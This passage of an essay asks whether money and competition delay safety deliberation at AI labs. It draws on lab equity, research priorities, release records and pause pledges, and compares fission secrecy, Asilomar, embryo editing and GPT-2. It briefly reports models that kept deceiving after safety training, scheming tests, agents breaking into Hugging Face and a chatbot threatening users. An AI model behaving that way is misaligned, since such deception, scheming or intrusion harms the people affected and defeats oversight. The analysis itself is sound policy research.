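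## What pay, research output and release records show

Public records now give some idea of the value of the pay and future shares that a worried employee gives up by leaving a frontier lab. Companies also leave records of which safety problems they study, when they release models, and what they promise to do if a model proves dangerous. These records are harder to embellish than survey answers, although companies still choose much of what they publish.

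### What staff stand to gain

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). At that price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (2026). At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, and the seven founders have about $19.9 billion each. If the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million.

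Pay was high before the sale too. Anthropic's staff cost the company more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

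The timing of the next model has little effect on an employee's salary but may have a large effect on the value of their shares. If a delay cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper. The shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading without any delay or disaster. But they were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, days after Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model. Other news moved the market that week, so this doesn't prove that investors approve of delay, but they evidently don't always punish it.

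Employees' incentives also depend on when they can sell their shares. Canelakes reports that most holders face restrictions on selling for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year. An employee who plans to sell next spring gains from anything that raises the price by then, and loses no money if the company's systems cause a disaster in ten years. But someone who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to object or resign, so great wealth may eventually make people less influenced by pay.

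### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares are together worth $112 billion at the offer price, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which nobody can enforce. About half the staff take part in a separate donation programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff.

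Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, seem to have been interested in giving before they had the money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, recounts how they discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car. People like them do not much resemble the start-up employee who mentioned his house and car.

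Generosity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the size of the gift depends on the share price. Canelakes calculates that a fall in that price from about $95 to $87.64 cut the likely value of the company's and employees' donations from $156 billion to $144 billion. Anthropic has also set up a charitable fund with 5% of its shares, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set level. An employee who wants to cure malaria therefore has a reason to hope that the next model is safe to sell, and may trust that hope more easily than one based on greed. Spamann's law students show that people can favour a side even when they gain nothing from a win.

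### Who can resist the investors

Anthropic has tried to limit the power of its shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, explains that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. The founders also hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters but no right to profits.

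If this arrangement works, outside investors can't force Anthropic to release a model early, but the pressure from competitors remains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic needs to grow quickly to meet them, whatever its founders think about money.

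Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. People with large shareholdings would then have the final say, which is the conflict of interest the trust was supposed to reduce.

### Safety research that pays for itself

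A company's choice of safety problems to study may also depend on what it gains from the answers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found the papers on the companies' websites and in a public archive, and assigned each to the research area that fitted it best. They then considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

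| Area of research | Papers | What a company gains or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful products and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability, or working out how a model reasons | 19 | Recruits, and possibly better model designs |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers who need high reliability |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Evidence for regulators and a claim to be safe |
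| Honest AI | 3 | More dependable products |
| Reducing a model's tendency to seek power | 3 | Little soon, and perhaps a less useful product |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Little soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Protection against leaks and privacy complaints |
| Deliberately building small misbehaving models to study | 1 | Little, with a risk of regulation and legal liability |

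The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on dangers from AI systems interacting with one another or on controlling a model its developer doesn't trust.

Training on human feedback is the clearest example of safety work that pays for itself. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also turns a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. A company that cared only about sales would still pay for it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer versions that already work over more speculative ones that need years of research.

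Experiments on small misbehaving models are at the other extreme. Hubinger, who responded to Coxon's resignation, led one in 2024, in which models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training. A result like this doesn't improve a product, and it may alarm the public, encourage regulation and help a court conclude that the company knew about a danger.

Incentives don't explain the whole pattern. Honest AI would help companies sell to hospitals and banks, yet only three papers were about it, perhaps because parts of it were still very theoretical. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its founders' interests more than its market. Power-seeking is a danger mainly in systems more capable than those of 2024, so the ignorance explanation would also account for few people having studied it by then.

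The count also misses work that companies kept secret, and some that they published. DeepMind, for example, had published papers on how AI systems cooperate, but their authors or titles didn't fit the search. More importantly, Delaney and colleagues didn't count research that made models more capable. Their figures therefore show how companies divided their published safety work, but not what share of their total research was on safety.

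Computing power would be a better measure, because a lab can't use the same processor hours for both safety and a new product. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team Leike co-led. He later complained that the team struggled to get enough, so a lab's promise isn't reliable evidence of how much computing power its safety work receives.

Companies have since started working on some of the neglected areas. In July 2026, reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developer, and noted that Google DeepMind had added misalignment to its safety policy. By then, there were capable models to test and legal deadlines were approaching in America and Europe, so better knowledge and stronger incentives are both plausible reasons for the change.

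### Release dates and safety reports

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that races create pressure to release systems before adequate testing. If so, the pressure should show in the dates of major releases.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its safety report on 8 August, 87 days later. The company had tested the model before the launch, but *The Washington Post* reported in July that staff had squeezed the main tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. OpenAI acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later.

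A company may test a model on time but report the results late. For people outside the company, the effect is similar to late testing, because they can't challenge the tests until the model is already in use. Calling the model "experimental" makes little difference if the public can use it.

The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. OpenAI was adding automated tests at the time, and their speed may partly explain the shorter reviews. But a company under no commercial pressure could have used the time it saved to test more.

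In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it judged the model too good at hacking for general release. The organisations were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A safety discussion had changed both who received a model and how it worked. That discussion took place after training, when the hacking ability could be measured, as the ignorance explanation would predict.

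| Model | First outside release | What is known about the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024, to the public | Tests before release; report 87 days after |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, to the public as an experiment | First safety document about three weeks after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organisations | Concern about hacking limited the release |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026, to the public | Safeguards in place at release |

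Four releases are too few to establish a trend, and the danger often begins before public release. Staff may use a model for months before that, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been released. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use "before broad internal use rather than after". If they described its practice correctly, OpenAI could assess a model's risks before release but after the first serious exposure to them.

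### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

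There is a reasonable argument for such a clause when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company protects fewer people by withholding a similar model. The argument is much weaker when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control. A rival's reckless release doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer, and a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger, as each fast lab did in the two-lab example.

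OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it would do so just as a rival was taking its customers. If every lab adopted a similar clause, one careless developer could give all the others permission to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's last condition slows this process but doesn't prevent it, since each lab could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the next weakest lab.

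Anthropic once took a more cautious position than OpenAI. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of dangerous ability and the protection each would require. According to PC Gamer, the policy required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. A third version, announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), dropped this commitment. Kaplan told TIME that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead".

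Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4, published in July 2026, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is the strongest evidence in the companies' records for the incentive explanation, because Anthropic gave its rivals' speed as a reason. The company had also considered the danger early and written down what it would do, so ignorance can't explain why it made the promise or why it dropped it.

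The change doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic put money first. Its leaders may have dropped the promise because they sincerely believe the world is safer with a careful company at the front, and keeping it threatened to leave them behind. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic gave up its hard commitments but credits it with doing so openly. Breaking the promise quietly, just before releasing a profitable model, would have been worse.

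Whatever the motive, though, an early safety promise gives outsiders little assurance if the company can rewrite it. Competitors are most likely to test the promise when it is hardest to keep.

### Grades from an outside panel

In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger limit. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this happened before governments had replaced the voluntary system with anything lasting.

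For the Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are some of the grades:

| Company | Overall | Safety policies | Existential safety | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
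| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, which covers preparation for keeping far more capable AI under control. Companies' concern for their reputation could explain this gap, because customers and recruits can see a published document more easily than progress on a hard technical problem. The gap could also reflect difficulty, since any company can publish its rules but nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, as Hubinger admitted about his own employer.

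All nine companies compete in the same industry, so competition alone, the simplest incentive explanation, can't account for Anthropic earning a C+ and xAI an F. Beliefs may explain some of the difference. The reviewers say that the leaders of Mistral, which had the lowest score, play down the danger from the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss it. That fits the sincere judgement explanation, although the opinion would also suit a company with little money to spend on safety.

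The reviewers also want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At both companies, the people with the greatest stake in a release may be the ones who decide whether it is safe.

The graders' own views may have influenced the grades. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and at least two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long campaigned about the danger of AI. Russell said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which is harsher than the wording of OpenAI's clause. A company that publishes little may also get a lower grade than its practices deserve. But readers can check the panel's finding about pause promises without relying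 on the grades, by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also make companies more careful, and calls this the "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, its rivals see that the practice attracts talented people, and they adopt it to avoid losing them. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

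Amodei's evidence comes from recruitment. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission.

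The mechanism is plausible because many of the people the labs compete to hire worry about safety. Delaney and colleagues also expected that a reputation for safe development would attract staff and customers. But Amodei's evidence is his own account of his company's success. When he describes the recruits, he doesn't name the practices or the rivals that copied them, or say how many recruits mentioned safety. Anthropic also benefits if regulators and investors believe his account.

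The spread of safety policies gives his theory some independent support. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. More recently, Anthropic gave outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI announced comparable arrangements in November 2026. Neither sequence proves that the rivals copied Anthropic, because governments were pressing all three companies for safety policies in 2023, and the White House Accord of September 2026 encouraged the use of embedded evaluators.

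The Index gives less support to the idea that careful companies raise standards at the others. If they do, grades should rise over time. Eight of the nine companies also had an overall grade in the previous edition, from December 2025. Since then, four of those grades have fallen, three have stayed the same and only Meta's has improved. The comparison covers barely half a year, and the companies might have done worse without Anthropic's example. But Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause shows that a leader can also make a weaker standard respectable.

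Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A safety-minded lab must therefore move fast enough to influence its rivals without moving so fast that it endangers everyone, and its staff have a financial reason to favour speed in doubtful cases.

Customers don't always reward restraint. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a security risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or stay away. Because the refusal put sales at risk, it is better evidence of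 sincerity than an essay. But it concerned how a customer could use finished models, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay building one.

Supporting regulation may be less costly for the big American labs than it looks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that they are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their business. Safety rules could protect an established company by imposing costs that smaller or foreign rivals can't afford. That would give the labs a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but it isn't evidence that they did so for that reason. Amodei's legislative proposals include a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, which would hold back the leading labs most.

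### What an accident would cost the company

Fear of lawsuits and lost customers could make a selfish company careful. Delaney and colleagues mention the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and harmed the company's reputation. Better work on robustness might have prevented the episode, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to do that work sooner.

It is less clear that customers punish a serious security failure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others that quarter, which he attributes mainly to the quality of the models. OpenAI might have done even better without the breach, but in this case customers seem to have cared more about which product worked best.

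Legal liability is limited because shareholders can lose no more than their shares, and because nobody could sue over human extinction. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 15% of the cost. Insurance can't cover the rest. Anthropic warned investors that after a catastrophic incident even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to pay.

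Nolan found that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing covered threats to its business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The filing's warnings have a legal purpose, since investors will find it hard to complain later about a danger they read about before buying. Anthropic charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, so the warnings don't seem to have deterred many buyers.

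Liability can even delay safety research. As Delaney and colleagues explain, a company that has studied how its product might fail is more likely to lose a negligence case after an accident, because it can't claim that it didn't know. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that it not study the risks. Amodei's first proposal for legislation, a duty to assess risks, would weaken this incentive if courts could punish a company for failing to assess them.

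## When scientists discussed dangers early: fission, gene splicing, embryo editing and GPT-2

Large fortunes, close rivals and unfamiliar technology are all present at frontier labs, so the labs' records can't show how much each one delays discussion of safety. Earlier cases had a different mix of these factors. Physicists in 1939 and biologists in 1974 had little money at stake in their next result, and in both years some of them tried to hold their own field back.

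### A pact that nearly worked

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone knew how to split a uranium atom. He had thought of the chain reaction, in which one broken nucleus releases particles that break others. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction couldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had patented the idea. Szilard complained that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge described the same problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, 45 years later.

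News of fission, the splitting of uranium, spread in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough neutrons, the particles that cause further splits. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep research on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

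Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was the only other one running the same kind of experiment. In February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might cable later about withholding results. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team reported that fission releases neutrons. That month German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. By early April Szilard and his friends had persuaded Fermi to delay his own papers and won support from physicists in Washington and Britain.

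Szilard's group saw that the desire for credit was an obstacle to withholding results, so it proposed that physicists still send papers to journals but that editors delay printing them. The submission dates would record who had been first.

Joliot refused anyway. "My opinion is to publish now," he cabled. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

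### What Joliot stood to gain

Joliot's team feared that rivals who did publish would eclipse it. The race was close. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview* (1964), Joliot's colleague Kowarski recalled that one Paris experiment gave its result eight days before Fermi's and another eight days after. Joliot had already narrowly missed discovering both the neutron and the positron. When he and his wife, Irène Curie, discovered artificial radioactivity in 1934, he danced around the room and said "Now, we are on time", according to the museum's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018).

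The team also had some financial motive, because it worried that it would have trouble raising funds to develop nuclear power if others published first. Within a month of refusing Szilard, it took out three patents on behalf of France's state research fund. Joliot then travelled to Brussels to propose a partnership with the company that owned the most important uranium mines, as Pierre Radvanyi recounts in Europhysics News (2009). Being first would have brought Joliot's laboratory funds as well as glory, but he had no company shares at stake, so his case is still fairly good evidence that scientists can reject a safety proposal for the sake of reputation, even with little commercial incentive to do so.

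His team also had reasons unrelated to its own advantage. It thought a bomb was many years away, because any design then imaginable needed tons of uranium. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. An inaccurate American news release had given the team the impression that the main secret was already out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, mentions only an earlier publication as his apparent reason. With so many respectable reasons, Joliot himself may not have known how much the wish to be first influenced him.

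The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, a leading American or the famous Danish physicist Niels Bohr had written to them. Bohr had agreed to cooperate, but the much less famous Victor Weisskopf signed the telegram to Paris. In the race models' terms, Joliot was in something like a stag hunt and had no assurance that the others would hold back. A message from Bohr might have given him that assurance, which is a point in favour of prominent voices, though it is only a guess.

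### Secrecy in wartime

American physicists did censor themselves a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked too. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, a rare substitute that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

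In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones and expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up a publication. Protecting scientists' credit may have helped Breit's plan succeed, but the failed plan of 1939 had protected it too. The war probably mattered more, since France was falling as Breit wrote his letters.

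The physicists withheld results from Germany without slowing their own work. Szilard drafted the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and he wanted the government to support the research. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens looked for scientists who refused to work on the bomb for moral reasons, and none of their examples dates from 1939. They attribute this mainly to the physicists' belief that a bomb was unlikely, their fear of Hitler and their professional habit of not speculating beyond the data. Their account supports the explanations based on ignorance and sincere judgement much better than the one based on incentives.

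### Five weeks before the test

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the bomb was almost ready. In Chicago, a committee of seven scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, advised the government not to use it on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in the desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race, in which other countries might overcome America's lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

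The forecast was good, but the advice came late. On 1 June, ten days before the Franck committee finished, the government's Interim Committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The Interim Committee reconsidered on 21 June but kept its recommendation, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held it until August, and it never reached the president, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

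Money and ignorance explain this delay poorly. The scientists on Franck's committee had no fortune to make from the bomb, and Szilard had foreseen such a weapon for more than a decade. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany would build one first. A race can evidently delay discussion of safety even when the people in it want only to survive.

They also felt obliged to answer the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money already spent. By then the project was a large institution and hard to stop, whereas in 1939 Szilard had been trying to organise only a handful of people. Because the report was secret, its authors couldn't appeal to public opinion.

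### The biologists' halt

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Paul Berg at Stanford and urged him not to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. No one had yet made such a bacterium. Pollack had heard about the plan at his own summer course from Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students. Berg agreed some months later to postpone the experiment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

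Other researchers soon showed that recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, could multiply inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter's eleven signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Their reason for stopping was a lack of knowledge, which LeCun treats as a reason to discuss safety later.

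Time's *Doomsday* noted that scientists had tried nothing like it since 1939. This time everybody complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar on the California coast and agreed that most of the research could continue under safety rules. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines that banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required secure laboratories or weakened bacteria for many others. The guidelines applied to scientists with NIH funding but not to private companies.

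The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. Perhaps the early precautions worked, but most biologists came to think they had overestimated the danger. That gives the ignorance explanation some support, since researchers needed experience to learn which precautions they could drop.

### How little money was at stake

No gene-splicing industry existed in 1974, so the halt cost nobody any sales. But some people already saw the technique's commercial potential. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a 1969 proposal by Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, to manufacture human hormones using altered bacteria. In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. It named as inventors Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter less than four months earlier.

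Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the patents eventually had more than 200 licensees, according to NHGRI's *1972*, a page by the US government's genome research institute. But in GW Law's *Bertram Rowland and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patent*, the attorney who wrote the patent application recalls hearing that Cohen thought the invention had no commercial use. If that is right, Cohen signed the letter without believing that it put a fortune at risk. The application also suggests that people can use a halt on experiments to prepare to profit when it ends.

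Some scientists lost more than others by holding back. Yi recounts that in 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer on the kind of cloning experiment that Mertz had been unable to do because of safety concerns. More senior scientists then got the patents. A professor can give up one experiment more easily than a student, who may be giving up the best result of a career. Szilard had the same problem in mind when he suggested paying young physicists for their silence.

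Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. The breach is evidence for the incentive explanation, because the commercial stakes had risen within a few years in the same field. But it is only one breach, and many biologists had become less afraid of the technique by then, which could also have made them less careful.

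### Keeping the rules in scientists' hands

Some critics think the biologists acted early partly to stop outsiders from regulating them. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the halt and to lift it. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers treated the matter as a technical problem of laboratory safety, which made biologists the natural people to solve it.

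The Asilomar agenda gives this view some support. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that people at the time feared new plagues, lasting environmental damage and changes to human evolution. But the organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people from the discussion. Yi cites other critics who complain that the meeting left out ethical questions and many of the people the technology might affect.

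However, Berg and his co-signatories had asked a government agency to supervise the research and write guidelines, which people trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. The critics can reply that the agency was the NIH, which funded much of the signatories' work and took advice from scientists like them, and that Congress might have been far less friendly.

The biologists could have been sincerely worried about infection and also keen to write their own rules. To the extent that the critics are right, self-interest made the discussion happen earlier. Scientists who expect regulation have a reason to discuss safety early, before somebody else does.

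### Edited children

Forty years later, scientists returned to the subject that Asilomar's organisers had set aside. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made it fairly cheap to alter an embryo's genes, and the resulting person would pass the changes on to any children. In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, wrote in *Science* with the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and others to discourage any attempt to create such people. In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the proposed use, but they supported continued laboratory research.

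Doudna and several other CRISPR pioneers had already helped to found companies, and universities were fighting over the patents. But those companies planned to treat patients with edits that their children would not inherit, so they lost little by opposing edited babies. Early restraint may even have helped them commercially. Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo, warned with colleagues in *Nature* that a public outcry over embryo editing could hold back other treatments.

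In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. He had founded biotechnology companies and may have hoped for business later, but the immediate reward was being first. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example".

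He Jiankui knew about the debate over embryo editing when he went ahead. He had discussed his ideas with several American scientists, and his team cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies. He took the report as encouragement, though it had concluded only that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

Some people who knew about the work kept their objections private. The Associated Press reported that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello criticised the project by email but remained an adviser for months. The pregnancy had already begun, so it is unclear whether a public protest would have prevented the births.

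The summit's organisers had no way to punish anyone who ignored them. In March 2019 a group that included Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a formal international moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that December, and China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. Discussion had started before the first births, but these firmer measures came afterwards.

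### A model in instalments

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

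This discussion took place after training but before full release. It counts as safety deliberation because it changed when and how OpenAI released a finished model, though nobody proposed not building it. OpenAI also had little to lose commercially by waiting. It was a non-profit with no commercial product when it announced GPT-2. It created a profit-making arm in March, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion.

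Many researchers suspected that withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while preventing others from checking its results. The decision attracted more attention than a routine release would have, and a young organisation seeking money and staff could use the attention. In that respect it resembles Altman's and Amodei's later warnings, which LeCun considers terrible marketing. But OpenAI also commissioned outside studies of the model and published findings that made its original worry look exaggerated, which a publicity stunt wouldn't have required.

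By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size, already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full model probably added little to the risk. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought that was too low to rely on the detector alone.

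Other people could also copy the model. In August two young researchers from Brown University released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They said delaying GPT-2 did little good if people like them could reproduce it. Fermi had made much the same objection in 1939, when he heard that Joliot had already published.

Nobody can tell how much misuse OpenAI prevented by delaying GPT-2's release, because it didn't release a comparable model immediately. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda operations had been using its later, more capable models. Its staff had foreseen a real kind of misuse when they warned about GPT-2, but that model was probably too weak to cause much of it.

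### Small fields and cheap pauses

The fission case contains three separate attempts, which gives six episodes to compare:

| Episode | What people stood to gain by going ahead | When they discussed the danger | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's pact, 1939 | Credit and research funds | Before anyone had shown that a chain reaction was possible | Joliot published |
| American secrecy, 1940 | Credit | Before the first reactor | Journals withheld papers |
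| Franck Report, 1945 | Military advantage | Five weeks before the first test | The government kept its plan |
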